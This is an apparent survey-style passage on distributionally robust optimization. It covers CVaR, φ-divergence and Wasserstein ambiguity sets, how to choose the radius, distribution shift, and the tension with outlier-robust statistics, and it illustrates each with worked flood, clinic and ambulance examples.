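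The cap is a φ-divergence in disguise, with φ equal to zero between 0 and 1/β and infinite elsewhere. Its dual is again a search over one number. For any τ and any weights below the cap,

E_P̂[wℓ] = τ + E_P̂[w(ℓ − τ)] ≤ τ + (1/β)E_P̂[max(ℓ − τ, 0)],

and the lowest value of the right side equals CVaR. In the example τ = 0.1, which gives 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 × 1.9 = 1.05.

A distribution P satisfies the cap exactly when P̂ can be written as βP + (1 − β)Q for some distribution Q. CVaR is thus the highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction β of the data. This reverses Huber's contamination model, because here the recorded data are the mixture and P is one of its components.

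CVaR comes from finance, where Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999) proposed conditions that any sensible measure of risk should satisfy. A *coherent risk measure* ρ assigns a number to each uncertain loss such that:

- adding a fixed amount to the loss in every case adds the same amount to ρ;
- multiplying the loss by a nonnegative number multiplies ρ by that number;
- a loss that is never larger than another does not have a higher ρ;
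- a mixture of two losses, such as a portfolio with half the money in each of two loans, has a ρ no higher than the same mixture of their separate values.

The largest expected loss over any set of distributions satisfies all four properties. Every expectation has the first three, and taking the largest preserves them. The fourth holds because the largest expected loss of a mixture is computed under a single distribution, so it cannot exceed the value obtained by choosing a separate distribution for each loss. Kuhn and colleagues credit Artzner and co-authors, and later Delbaen, with proving the converse, that under a technical continuity condition every coherent risk measure is the largest expected loss over some set of distributions.

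Some common measures fail these conditions. Banks have long used *value-at-risk*, a quantile of the loss. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 4% chance of losing 100. With all the money in one loan, value-at-risk at the 95% level is zero, because the chance of default is below 5%. With half the money in each, the chance of at least one default is 7.8%, so value-at-risk rises to 50 even though the lender has diversified. CVaR over the worst 5% falls from 80 to 51.6. The mean plus half a standard deviation breaks the third condition. In the example with nine losses of 2.0 and one of 0.1, it is 2.095, higher than its value for a certain loss of 2.0. The chi-square worst case avoids this because its weights cannot be negative.

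Because of this equivalence, we cannot infer the reason for caution from a cautious choice alone. A town that trusts its records completely but dislikes large losses may minimize CVaR. If it does, it will make the same decisions as a town that cares only about expected loss but suspects that its future will resemble the worst fifth of its past.

### What reweighting leaves out

If the river had not flooded in the ten recorded years, every loss would be 0.1. The worst-case risk over a KL or chi-square ball would then be 0.1 at every radius, because reweighting equal losses does not change their average. These sets therefore protect against a rare disaster only if the records contain one.

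The restriction to recorded cases also means that a KL ball around P̂ never contains the true distribution if that distribution is continuous, as it is for rainfall or stock returns. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, point out that a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any exact value, whereas every distribution in the ball puts all its probability on n exact values. This holds for any radius and any amount of data. The ball can still give an adequate safety margin, just as the ellipsoids in robust optimization can without containing what actually occurs, but the simplest argument for a guarantee, that the true distribution lies inside the set, no longer applies.

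A φ-divergence also ignores how similar two cases are. Suppose a faulty gauge reads 1 centimeter too high. The true levels all differ slightly from the recorded ones, so their KL divergence from the records is infinite, as it would be if they were 10 meters higher. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, illustrate the problem with a photograph from a device that loses contrast. They compared the brightness histogram of the recorded image with those of the true image and of one too dark to show much detail. The KL divergence was 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL ball around the recorded histogram that contains the true one also contains the dark one. They chose the images to make this point, but small measurement errors have the same effect on any finely measured quantity.

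### Moving cases instead of reweighting them

The *Wasserstein distance* takes into account how similar outcomes are. If P̂ is thought of as ten equal piles of sand, one at each recorded case, then turning P̂ into P means moving sand. Each unit moved from ẑ to z adds c(z, ẑ), usually the distance between the two points, to a total. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that any plan for moving the sand can achieve. In the photograph example it was 30.7 for the true histogram and 84.0 for the dark one, so it correctly ranked the true histogram as closer. The gauge error of 1 centimeter gives a distance of 1 centimeter. A Wasserstein ball also contains continuous distributions.

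Pflug and Wozabal introduced these sets in 2007 for portfolios with finitely many possible returns. When the returns could take any value, the best methods still relied on a slow search that might miss the optimum. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn avoided this search for a large class of problems by taking the dual.

The dual again works by putting a price on nature's freedom. She has a budget r for the average cost of moving the recorded cases. Replace the budget with a price λ for each unit of cost. She can then treat the cases separately, because nothing connects them except the budget, and she moves each one to wherever the loss minus the price of the move is highest. Adding back λr for the budget gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk for every λ, and the lowest such bound is exact:

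inf over λ ≥ 0 of λr + (1/n) Σ max over z of [ℓ(z) − λc(z, ẑᵢ)].

Blanchet and Murthy, and independently Gao and Kleywegt, proved this for very general costs, spaces and nominal distributions. The result requires a positive radius and an upper semicontinuous loss, meaning one without downward jumps at isolated points or boundaries. If the loss is the maximum of several concave functions and the possible cases form a convex set, the expression becomes a finite convex program.

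To apply the formula, the town needs more than its ten losses, because a Wasserstein ball also depends on where the cases lie and how the loss changes between them. A φ-divergence ball depends only on how the losses are distributed, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn observe. Suppose the river peaked 1 meter below the top of its banks in each dry year and 1 meter above it in the flood year. The loss is 0.1 plus 1.9 for each meter above the top of the banks. Let r be 0.15 meters.

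Raising the flood by a meter uses 0.1 of the allowed distance r and adds 0.19 to the expected loss. Raising a dry year adds less loss for the same distance, because the first meter does no damage. The worst case therefore uses the whole distance on the flood, raising it by 1.5 meters. The flood loss rises from 2.0 to 4.85, and the worst-case risk is (0.9 + 4.85)/10 = 0.575. The dual gives the same value, with λ = 1.9, λr = 0.285 and a remaining term equal to the recorded mean loss of 0.29.

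This equals the worst-case risk over the chi-square ball, but the worst cases differ. Reweighting the data makes a flood of the recorded height two and a half times as likely, while moving the data keeps the flood probability at 10% but makes the flood much higher. A town choosing between a flood warning system and a higher wall may choose differently under the two sets.

Now suppose the valley is so wide that the river cannot rise more than 2 meters above its banks. Raising the flood to 2 meters uses 0.10 of the budget and leaves 0.05 for a dry year. Moving the whole dry year to 2 meters would use 0.3, so Nature moves only a sixth of that year's probability. The worst-case risk is 0.543. Gao and Kleywegt proved that whenever a worst distribution exists, there is one that moves each recorded case to a single place, except for at most one case that it splits in two, so it has at most n + 1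 points.

With the flood removed from the records, the nine dry years still give a worst-case risk of 0.29, because the ambiguity set includes distributions that move 5% of the probability from a dry year to a flood of 2 meters. The sets that only reweight the observed years gave 0.1.

### The choice of transport cost

Without the 2-meter limit, the worst-case risk in the example was the mean plus r times the slope of the loss. Kuhn and colleagues prove this for every convex loss of limited steepness when c is the ordinary distance and cases can lie anywhere in space:

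worst-case risk = mean loss + r × (steepest slope of the loss).

Each unit of transport can raise the expected loss by at most the steepest slope of the loss. If the loss is convex, moving a little probability far enough in the right direction gets arbitrarily close to that limit. The formula links DRO to the penalties on large coefficients that statisticians have long added to their models. It also explains a 2012 result of Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, that a robust investor ends up dividing the money equally as r grows. For a portfolio, the slope of the loss is the size of the vector of holdings, and as r grows, the penalty on this size outweighs any difference in estimated returns.

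The same formula shows that a larger radius may change the worst-case risk without changing the decision. Suppose we choose x to minimize the average of |z − x|. The slope is 1 for every x, so the worst-case risk is the sample average plus r, and the best x is the sample median at any radius. The radius can change the decision only if the slope depends on x.

The cost function can matter as much as the radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an extreme example in which the data are all at zero, the loss is z² and the cost is ordinary distance. With r = 0.01, nature can move a ten-thousandth of the probability to z = 100, for an expected loss of 1, or a millionth to z = 10,000, for an expected loss of 100. Moving less probability farther raises the expected loss without limit, so the worst-case risk is infinite at every positive radius. If the cost is instead the squared distance, each move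 uses as much of the budget r as it adds to the expected loss, and the worst-case risk equals r.

The table shows how the town's result changes with the cost. In each row, d is how many meters nature moves a case.

| Cost of a move | Budget | What nature does | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.15 | raises the flood by 1.5 meters | 0.575 |
| d² | 0.15² | raises the flood by 0.47 meters | 0.380 |
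| nothing up to 0.15 meters, infinite beyond | 0 | raises the flood by 0.15 meters | 0.319 |
| 1 for any move (levels up to 2 meters) | 0.15 | turns 15% of the years from dry to a 2-meter flood | 0.860 |

The town would build the wall under the first and last costs but not under the other two. The third cost allows every recorded case to move by up to 0.15 meters, so the worst-case risk is the average, over the recorded cases, of the worst loss within that distance. Adversarial training of neural networks uses the same objective. The last cost turns the Wasserstein distance into total variation, so total variation is both a φ-divergence and a transport distance. Under this cost, changing a dry year into one with a 2-meter flood is no harder than raising its water level by a centimeter.

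In 2023, Bennouna and Van Parys studied sets that combine the last two kinds of change. Nature may shift every case by up to r and also move a fraction r of the probability anywhere. With r = 0.1 and levels capped at 2 meters, Nature raises the recorded flood by 10 centimeters and turns one dry year into a 2-meter flood, which brings the worst-case risk to 0.689.

Gao and Kleywegt suggest matching the transport cost to the application and note that it need not be symmetric. If a gauge sometimes sticks at low readings, that is a reason to give upward moves a lower cost than downward ones. When cases have several features, the planner must also decide how many centimeters of river level are equivalent to an hour less of warning. The data do not determine these choices, so a Wasserstein set requires a judgment about which cases are similar as well as about the radius.

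### Data about something else

An ordinary Wasserstein set requires data on the quantity that affects the decision. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, relax this requirement. They give the example of a policymaker in a pandemic who needs to know who meets whom but only has data from a social network. There is no obvious way to measure the distance between a person in one network and a person in the other. Chen and colleagues therefore use the *Gromov–Wasserstein distance*, which matches points in the two spaces so that pairs close in one are also close in the other. The ambiguity set contains every distribution over the outcomes whose pattern of distances is similar enough to that of the data.

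They tested the idea on 40 draws from six points on a curve. The space of outcomes was the same curve bent into three dimensions. An alternative method first estimates the distribution on the bent curve and then puts a Wasserstein ball around the estimate. The true distribution was at a squared distance of 0.0340 from this estimate, while a misleading one that omitted part of the curve was slightly closer, at 0.0333, so any ball that included the true distribution also included the misleading one. Under the Gromov–Wasserstein distance from the original data, the true distribution was at most 0.024 away and the misleading one at least 0.035. This is a single constructed example, and the alternative failed by only 2%, so it shows that the new sets can help but not how often they will.

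Relying only on distances between pairs can also make opposite distributions indistinguishable. Suppose the town had no records of river levels, only data from another source with nine cases at one point and one case 2 meters away. If the town's river can peak either 1 meter below its banks or 1 meter above them, this pattern exactly fits both nine dry years with one flood and nine floods with one dry year. Both distributions are in the set even at a radius of zero, and the worst-case risk is 1.81.

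## How large should the set be?

In the riverside town example, with a Wasserstein set and ordinary distance, the wall is worth its cost at any radius above about 6 centimeters, but the town had no way to tell whether 6 centimeters was a lot. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) describes the general dilemma. If the radius is too small, DRO gives nearly the same decision as ERM and loses its purpose. If it is too large, the planner pays for protection she doesn't need.

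### A budget for errors

Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, let the planner choose a number Γ and protected the plan against errors in any Γ of the coefficients, since they thought it unlikely that all would take their worst values at once. If a constraint has n uncertain coefficients and coefficient j can be off by at most δⱼ, the robust constraint is

Σ aⱼ⁰xⱼ + (the sum of the Γ largest values of δⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b.

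Setting Γ = 0 gives the nominal constraint, and setting Γ = n gives Soyster's. If Γ is not a whole number, one more coefficient can change by the remaining fraction of its range.

The sum of the Γ largest terms is the optimal value of a small linear program, in which nature chooses numbers zⱼ between 0 and 1 that add up to at most Γ to maximize Σ δⱼ|xⱼ|zⱼ. The dual minimizes Γλ + Σ pⱼ, subject to λ + pⱼ ≥ δⱼ|xⱼ| and λ, pⱼ ≥ 0. Putting the dual into the planner's problem keeps that problem linear, whereas an ellipsoidal set would add a square root. Linearity matters most when the decisions must be whole numbers, because nonlinear constraints make such problems much harder to solve.

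The plan will probably still work even if more than Γ coefficients turn out to be wrong. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the probability of a violation is at most exp(−Γ²/2n). Bertsimas and Sim also derived a sharper bound from the binomial distribution, which is roughly 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n) for large n. The table shows how large Γ must be for each bound to fall below 1%.

| Uncertain coefficients | Γ from exp(−Γ²/2n) | Γ from the sharper bound | Sharper Γ as a share of n |
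|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

Five coefficients need full protection because all five errors can easily be harmful at once. If each error is equally likely to be at either end of its range, the chance of this is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

Bertsimas and Sim use the phrase "price of robustness" for how much the protection worsens the objective. Suppose a van can carry 2,000 kilograms, and each parcel has a nominal weight of 10 kilograms but may be up to 1 kilogram lighter or heavier. By nominal weight, 200 parcels fit, but the load would be too heavy about half the time. A driver who wants complete certainty can take only 181. If she only needs to keep the risk below 1%, she can take 196, since Γ is then about 33.6 and 1,960 + 33.6 is less than 2,000. Certainty reduces the load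 by 9.5%, and a 99% guarantee reduces it by 2%.

As with an ellipsoid, the small loss from using a budget set depends on the errors being independent. *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet, 2021) extended the theory to errors that may depend on each other. For a budget set, its general bound is exp(−Γ²/2n²), which is about 98.5% for the van and so guarantees almost nothing. A weak bound is unavoidable, since one faulty scale could understate the weight of every parcel.

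For independent errors, Bertsimas and colleagues also give the bound exp(−s²/2), which the planner can calculate after solving the problem. Here s is the plan's slack in the nominal constraint divided by √(Σ δⱼ²xⱼ²). A planner can use this bound to check whether a plan with a small Γ is safer than the general bound suggests.

### Covering the true distribution

With enough data, a planner can choose the ambiguity set as a *confidence region*, which contains the true distribution with a stated probability such as 95%. If the region does contain it, the true risk of every decision is at most its worst-case risk. That includes the decision she picks, so the bound holds despite the optimizer's curse.

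For the moment sets of Delage and Ye, Delage reports that with n cases from a bounded region, the limits on the mean and covariance can tighten, with γ₁ shrinking in proportion to 1/n and γ₂ − 1 in proportion to 1/√n. In the earlier example with an estimated mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, γ₁ = 0.04 allowed a true mean between 94 and 106. At these rates, four times as much data would narrow this range to between 97 and 103 and reduce γ₂ from 1.2 to 1.1.

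For a φ-divergence set with k possible outcomes, the radius comes from the classical chi-square test. In large samples, n times the chi-square divergence between the true distribution and the records approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, so the radius is the 95% quantile of that distribution divided by n. For KL divergence, the radius is half as large.

The town faces two outcomes, flood or no flood, so the quantile is 3.84, and ten years of records give a chi-square radius of 0.384. The set then includes flood probabilities up to 0.286, which gives a worst-case risk of 0.64, so the town builds the wall. With more than 103 years of records and the same flood frequency, the radius would be too small to justify the wall. But the approximation is poor with only one recorded flood, and an exact 95% confidence interval for the flood probability extends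 to 0.445.

For Wasserstein sets, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used a theorem about how close the empirical distribution is likely to be to the true one. If the data have m features and the true distribution has light tails, the probability that the two are more than r apart is at most c₁exp(−c₂nr^max(m,2)) for r ≤ 1. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on the tails, and the case m = 2 needs a slightly different formula. Setting the bound equal to an allowed failure probability β gives

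r = (log(c₁/β)/(c₂n))^(1/max(m,2)).

With more than two features, the radius shrinks like n^(−1/m). To halve it, a planner with ten features needs 1,024 times as much data.

The rate is slow because, in many dimensions, most new cases are far from every recorded point. If all the probability of the true distribution is moved to the n recorded points, it must travel on average at least the average distance from a new case to the nearest recorded one. In m dimensions, balls of radius s around the recorded points have a total volume proportional to ns^m, so they cover much of the space only when s is about n^(−1/m). If cases are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1 in ten dimensions, the average distance to the nearest of 1,000 points is at least 0.41, wherever the points are. With a million points, the bound is 0.21.

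*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes the rate as essentially optimal, so no better theorem can remove this obstacle in general. Further knowledge about the data can help, though. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) assumes that the planner knows the causal structure that produced the data and that the sources of noise are independent. She can then use this independence to build a better nominal distribution than the raw list of cases. For example, if two features are independent, she can pair each recorded value of one with every recorded value of the other, which turns 1,000 cases into a million.

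### Covering only what the decision needs

In *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) choose the smallest radius at which the set has, say, a 95% probability of containing at least one distribution for which the truly optimal decision is optimal. That distribution need not be the true one, which a planner usually doesn't need the set to contain.

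Suppose the decision is an estimate of the average case, with squared error as the loss. The best estimate under any distribution is its mean, so the set only has to contain some distribution with the true mean. The nearest such distribution shifts every recorded case by the error in the sample mean, so the radius only has to be as large as that error. In the ten-dimensional cube with 1,000 cases, the error is below 0.039 with 95% probability, whereas covering the true distribution takes a radius of at least 0.41. With a million cases, the 95% bound on the error falls to 0.0012, because errors in a mean shrink like n^(−1/2) in any dimension.

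Blanchet and colleagues proved that the same rate typically holds for other problems. One of them is the *square-root lasso*, a form of linear regression that minimizes the root of the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. They showed that this is a DRO problem in which λ is the square root of the radius. Under standard conditions, their formula for d predictors is

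λ = (π/(π − 2)) × Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2d)/√n,

where 1 − α is the confidence level. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, λ is about 0.30 for 100 predictors and only about 0.40 for 10,000.

Gao objected that the general n^(−1/2) result holds only as n goes to infinity with the dimension fixed, while people often use robust methods because they have little data. He proved a finite-sample guarantee by a different argument, which does not require the set to cover the optimal decision. As in the earlier formula with the steepest slope, DRO adds a term to the average loss that is roughly the radius times a measure of how much the loss varies between cases. The sampling error in the average loss is roughly proportional to the same measure divided by √n, so a radius of order n^(−1/2) makes the added term large enough to offset it. Under Gao's conditions, the true risk of every decision is then at most its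 worst-case risk plus a remainder of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

These results remove much of the difficulty caused by the n^(−1/m) rate. Like the ellipsoids of robust optimization, a Wasserstein set can therefore be useful without containing the truth.

### Cross-validation

Planners often choose the radius by trying several values. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend this even though they proved the coverage guarantee, because their formula gives a radius that is too large in practice. The formula's constants come from loose bounds in the proof, and the only information it uses from the data is the number of observations.

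In the *holdout method*, the planner sets aside some of the data, such as a fifth. She solves the problem on the rest with many different radii and keeps the radius whose decision has the lowest average loss on the data she set aside. In five-fold *cross-validation*, she divides the data into five parts and repeats this with each part set aside in turn. She then averages the five radii and solves the problem on all the data using their average.

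Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested both methods on a simulated market with ten assets. As they increased the radius from zero, the portfolios performed better on new data up to a critical radius and then worse. Near this radius, the probability that the worst-case risk was a valid upper bound rose sharply toward 1. They saw this in all their simulations but could not prove it. Cross-validation led to slightly better portfolios than a single holdout and much more reliable bounds, but took five times as much computation. Blanchet and colleagues found that their own radius performed about as well as cross-validation on simulated and real data, and choosing it did not require solving the problem for many candidate radii.

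The radius with the lowest loss on held-out data may not give a trustworthy bound. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) therefore finds the robust decision for each candidate radius and counts how often the average loss over a batch of data stays within the worst-case risk. The planner then uses this frequency to choose a radius. The range of candidates does not shrink as the dataset grows, so the planner can still choose a large radius if the model behind the nominal distribution is persistently wrong.

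### When the population changes

Both confidence regions and ordinary cross-validation calibrate the radius to sampling error. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume that the recorded cases are independent draws from the distribution the decision will face. Under this assumption, it makes sense for the radius to shrink toward zero as the data accumulate. But if the deployment distribution differs from the one that produced the data, recording more cases does not reduce the distance between them.

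Suppose a clinic can pay a visiting doctor either $1 per minute or a flat $21.50 per visit. Last year it recorded 10,000 visits, which lasted 20 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 10. A Wasserstein radius of 0.2 minutes covers the error in the mean, so the worst-case average cost of paying by the minute is $20.20 per visit, and the clinic chooses that contract. Cross-validation would lead to the same choice, because the held-out visits also last about 20 minutes on average.

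Then a neighboring practice closes, and its patients come to account for 30% of the clinic's visits. They are older, and their visits last 30 minutes on average. The clinic's average visit now lasts 23 minutes and costs $23. The new distribution is at least 3 minutes away from the old one, about 15 times the radius. With only 100 records and the same mean and standard deviation, the radius would have been about 2 minutes and the worst-case cost $22, so the clinic would have chosen the flat fee. That would have been the better contract, but only by luck. The extra 9,900 records reduced the clinic's uncertainty about its earlier mix of patients, not about the new one.

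By contrast, researchers who study distribution shift often keep the radius fixed as the sample grows. Gao lists several theoretical papers motivated by distribution shift and adversarial learning that do this.

### Choosing a radius for a shift

A planner can sometimes turn a forecast into a radius. If the clinic had heard about the closure, it could have estimated that up to 30% of its visits might come from the new patients and last 10 minutes longer. The resulting shift is 3 minutes, and adding 0.2 for sampling error gives a radius of 3.2. The worst-case cost is then $23.20, so the clinic takes the flat fee. The estimate may be wrong, but clinic managers can discuss it more easily than an abstract distance between distributions.

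A planner can also set the radius from past shifts, although she usually has far fewer shifts than cases. If she has measured 19 yearly shifts, and the next one is no more likely to be the largest than any of those, a radius equal to the largest past shift has a 5% chance of being too small. The clinic's 10,000 visits all came from one year, so they contain no yearly shift. Shifts are also hard to measure when there are many features. Two samples of 1,000 cases from the same ten-dimensional cube are on average at least 0.41 apart, even though the population has not changed. Before treating the distance between two years as a shift, a planner should compare it with the distance between random samples of the same size from a single year.

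When forecasts are frequent, their errors show how far outcomes tend to fall from what the planner expected. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) proposes learning a radius that changes with current conditions, trained to approximate a high quantile of the next forecast error. If the target is the 95% quantile, an error above the radius carries a penalty 19 times as large per unit as an error below it. Further training adjusts the radius to improve the decisions, with one penalty to prevent unnecessary growth and another to prevent collapse. This can capture recurring changes, such as volatile seasons, but a model trained on last year's visits would not have anticipated the closure of the neighboring practice.

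Any estimate of a future shift is uncertain, so it helps to know how errors in it affect performance. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares DRO with *robust satisficing*, in which the planner sets an acceptable loss and limits how fast the expected loss can rise above it as the distribution moves away from the data. If the assumed shift is much smaller than the true one, robust satisficing can do better. Once the assumed shift exceeds the true one, the ambiguity set covers the deployment distribution and DRO does better. If the assumed shift is far too large, DRO becomes too cautious and its performance worsens again. A moderate overestimate is therefore safer for DRO than a large error in either direction.

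Recent data can reduce reliance on such guesses. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Keehan and co-authors (2025) give older cases less weight in the nominal distribution to allow for gradual drift. This weighting increases sampling error. If each case gets 1% less weight than the one after it, the weighted average is no more precise than an ordinary average of about 199 cases, however long the records are.

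Şen and colleagues build a separate ambiguity set around each source of data and consider only the distributions that belong to all of them. They match each set to the flaws of its source. They suggest a set in which each data point can move by at most the size of the noise for measurements with bounded noise, and a total variation ball whose radius reflects the fraction of outliers for data with outliers. For data from a different population, they use a Wasserstein ball whose radius reflects the size of the shift.

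Suppose the clinic applies this after the closure, using 100 recent visits that averaged 23 minutes. Because the sample is small, the radius must be about 2.2 to cover sampling error, which gives a worst-case cost of $25.20 from the recent data alone. Last year's records with a radius of 3.2 give a worst-case cost of $23.20, and combining the two sets gives the same figure. If the recent visits had averaged 27 minutes, no distribution would belong to both sets, and the clinic would know that at least one radius was too small.

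Combining sources this way is hard to compute. Known exact methods consider every combination of one case from each source, so three sources with 1,000 cases each produce a billion combinations. Even deciding whether any distribution belongs to all the sets can be NP-hard. Şen and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on the worst-case risk by solving a problem whose size grows in proportion to the total number of cases. When they trained a classifier from noisy moments and histograms, this method fell short of the best possible result by roughly half as much as training on a single set did. The planner still has to supply the radius for each shifted source.

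## Corrupted training data and changed deployment call for opposite responses

The clinic in the last section had accurate records, but its future patients differed from its past ones. In Huber's problem the records themselves are wrong, and the statistician wants to learn about the clean distribution behind them. Researchers call the solutions to both problems "robust", and Kuhn and colleagues note that Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that cope with outliers. Yet an extreme case should count for less than an ordinary one if it is an error, and for more if it is real and may become more common.

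### One slow ambulance

An ambulance station recorded ten trips to the hospital, which took 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 60 minutes. The dispatcher wants a single prediction for future trips, with squared error as the loss. Under ERM she predicts the mean, 15 minutes, which is longer than nine of the ten trips.

If she suspects that the 60 is a typing error, she can look for the prediction that most closely fits whichever nine of the ten trips it can fit best. This leaves out the 60 and gives 10 minutes. Huber's estimator with k = 1.4 and an ordinary spread of one minute gives 10.2.

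Now suppose she believes snow really did block the road and winter may bring more such trips. She can minimize CVaR over the worst 20%, which allows for the probability of any trip rising from 0.1 to as much as 0.5. The two worst-predicted trips are then the 60-minute and 8-minute ones, and the best prediction is their midpoint, 34 minutes.

The table gives the mean squared error of each prediction on future trips, if ordinary trips resemble the other nine.

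| Prediction | The 60 is an error | Slow trips are real and stay at 1 in 10 | Slow trips rise to 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (trimmed) | 1.3 | 251 | 1,251 |
| 15 (ERM) | 26 | 226 | 1,026 |
| 34 (DRO) | 577 | 587 | 627 |

Each prediction is the best of the three in one column. DRO does badly in the first two columns, so it is justified only if the dispatcher believes the slow trip was real and also expects slow trips to become much more common. If the last entry had been 600, the trimmed prediction would still be 10, but ERM would give 69 and DRO 304. The ten numbers don't show which column applies, so she would have to ask the driver to find out.

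### Before or after the decision

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute the conflict to the order of moves in the game against nature. In DRO, the statistician sees uncorrupted data and makes a decision, and nature then picks the deployment distribution from the ambiguity set.

In robust statistics, nature moves first by corrupting the distribution that generates the data. The statistician then responds to the corrupted sample, but her loss depends on the clean distribution. Blanchet and colleagues write this as a max-min game, which is harder for nature because it has to anticipate her response. They argue that she can be somewhat optimistic, since nature has already moved and the sample still contains information about the clean distribution. She can therefore try to undo the corruption.

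A more basic difference than the order of moves is what nature can change. In Huber's problem it can corrupt the evidence about the clean distribution, whereas in DRO it can change the cases on which the decision will be judged. The order of moves is a helpful intuition but only part of the difference, because Huber's 1964 game has a saddle point, so neither side would gain from moving second. Blanchet and colleagues say they introduced the ordering mainly to motivate the contrast between the two kinds of estimator.

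### Optimizing over the best distribution

One way to undo contamination is to list the clean distributions that could lie behind the data and to choose the decision x and the distribution Q together, so that the fit is as good as possible:

min over x of min over Q in ℛ of E_Q[ℓ(x, Z)].

Here ℛ is the set of candidate clean distributions. Jiang and Xie (2021), in *Distributionally Favorable Optimization*, studied this best-case problem in general and showed that it reproduces many estimators from robust statistics.

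In the simplest example, ℛ is the set used for CVaR, which contains every reweighting of the ten trips that gives no trip a probability above 1/9. These are the distributions that could remain after removing a tenth of the data. The best case gives the 60-minute trip no weight, and the prediction is 10. The worst case over the same set removes the 12-minute trip, which fits best, and the prediction is 15.3. In regression, the best-case version is *least trimmed squares*, which fits a line to whichever k points have the smallest squared errors. Jiang and Xie point out that replacing the inner minimum in this problem with a maximum gives CVaR minimization.

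They also derived the sample median from squared errors. Choose a prediction x and positive weights wᵢ to minimize Σ wᵢ(x − zᵢ)², subject to Σ 1/wᵢ = n². For a fixed x, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ |x − zᵢ|)² ≤ Σ wᵢ(x − zᵢ)² × Σ 1/wᵢ,

so the lowest possible value of the sum is the square of the average absolute error. The median minimizes that average. The best weights are inversely proportional to each observation's distance from x, so distant observations count for less. These weights need not sum to 1, however, so they do not always form a probability distribution.

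Best-case optimization can be statistically as good as any method. Blanchet and colleagues derive one such result from work by Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt. If the clean data have light tails and contamination affects a fraction ε of the probability mass, the best-case estimate of a d-dimensional mean from n samples has an error of order ε√log(1/ε) + √(d/n). No estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

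The theorem restricts the candidates to *resilient* distributions, whose mean barely moves when one removes any small part of the probability. This assumption separates errors from rare cases. If one trip in ten really takes an hour, the distribution of trip times is not resilient, because removing those trips moves the mean from 15 minutes to 10. By assuming resilience, the dispatcher rules out that possibility before she looks at the data.

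The optimistic problem is also harder to solve. The worst-case risk of a convex loss is convex in the decision, but the best-case risk usually isn't, and Jiang and Xie showed that minimizing it is NP-hard in general. The problem can also have several solutions. If the dispatcher allowed each trip a probability of up to 0.5, the best case could put all the weight on two identical trips, so 9, 10 and 11 would all appear to be perfect predictions.

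Jiang and Xie were mainly interested in cases that are extreme because of the decision rather than a recording error. In one of their examples, the planner picks x ≥ 1 and later needs a number y between 0 and 10 with |ξ|y ≥ x, where ξ has a standard normal distribution. No such y exists when ξ is too close to zero, and they then treat the cost as infinite. Ordinary outlier detection would remove values of ξ far from zero, which cause no trouble. The best-case approach instead drops the 8% of values closest to zero, and the expected cost becomes about 3.05. But those values can really occur, so by dropping them the planner accepts an 8% chance that her plan will fail, as she would under a constraint that only has to hold with 92% probability.

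### What outliers do to worst-case training

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found that the conflict matters in practice when training neural networks with DRO. They first trained a small network on 5,049 cases from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They compared ERM with CVaR and chi-square DRO on average accuracy and *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any demographic group. The DRO models did worse than ERM on both measures, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Their training losses fell steadily, so the optimizer did not cause these problems.

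The researchers then trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 cases with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 cases. On the remaining data, DRO performed well and was stable. This does not prove that the deleted cases were errors, because the procedure also removes real cases that are hard to predict. A second test is more convincing because the added outliers were certainly errors. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in the trimmed data, ERM performed only slightly worse, but both DRO methods became much worse and less stable.

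Their remedy, DORO, combines the best case and the worst case. It looks for the distribution with the lowest DRO risk among those that could remain after removing a fraction ε of the data. In each training step, the algorithm discards the fraction ε of the batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. In the ambulance example, setting ε = 0.1 discards the 60-minute trip, and the prediction falls from 34 to 10.

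The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, on COMPAS and two larger datasets. The CelebA task is to detect blond hair in photographs of faces, and the CivilComments task is to detect toxic online comments.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square | Chi-square with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
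| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

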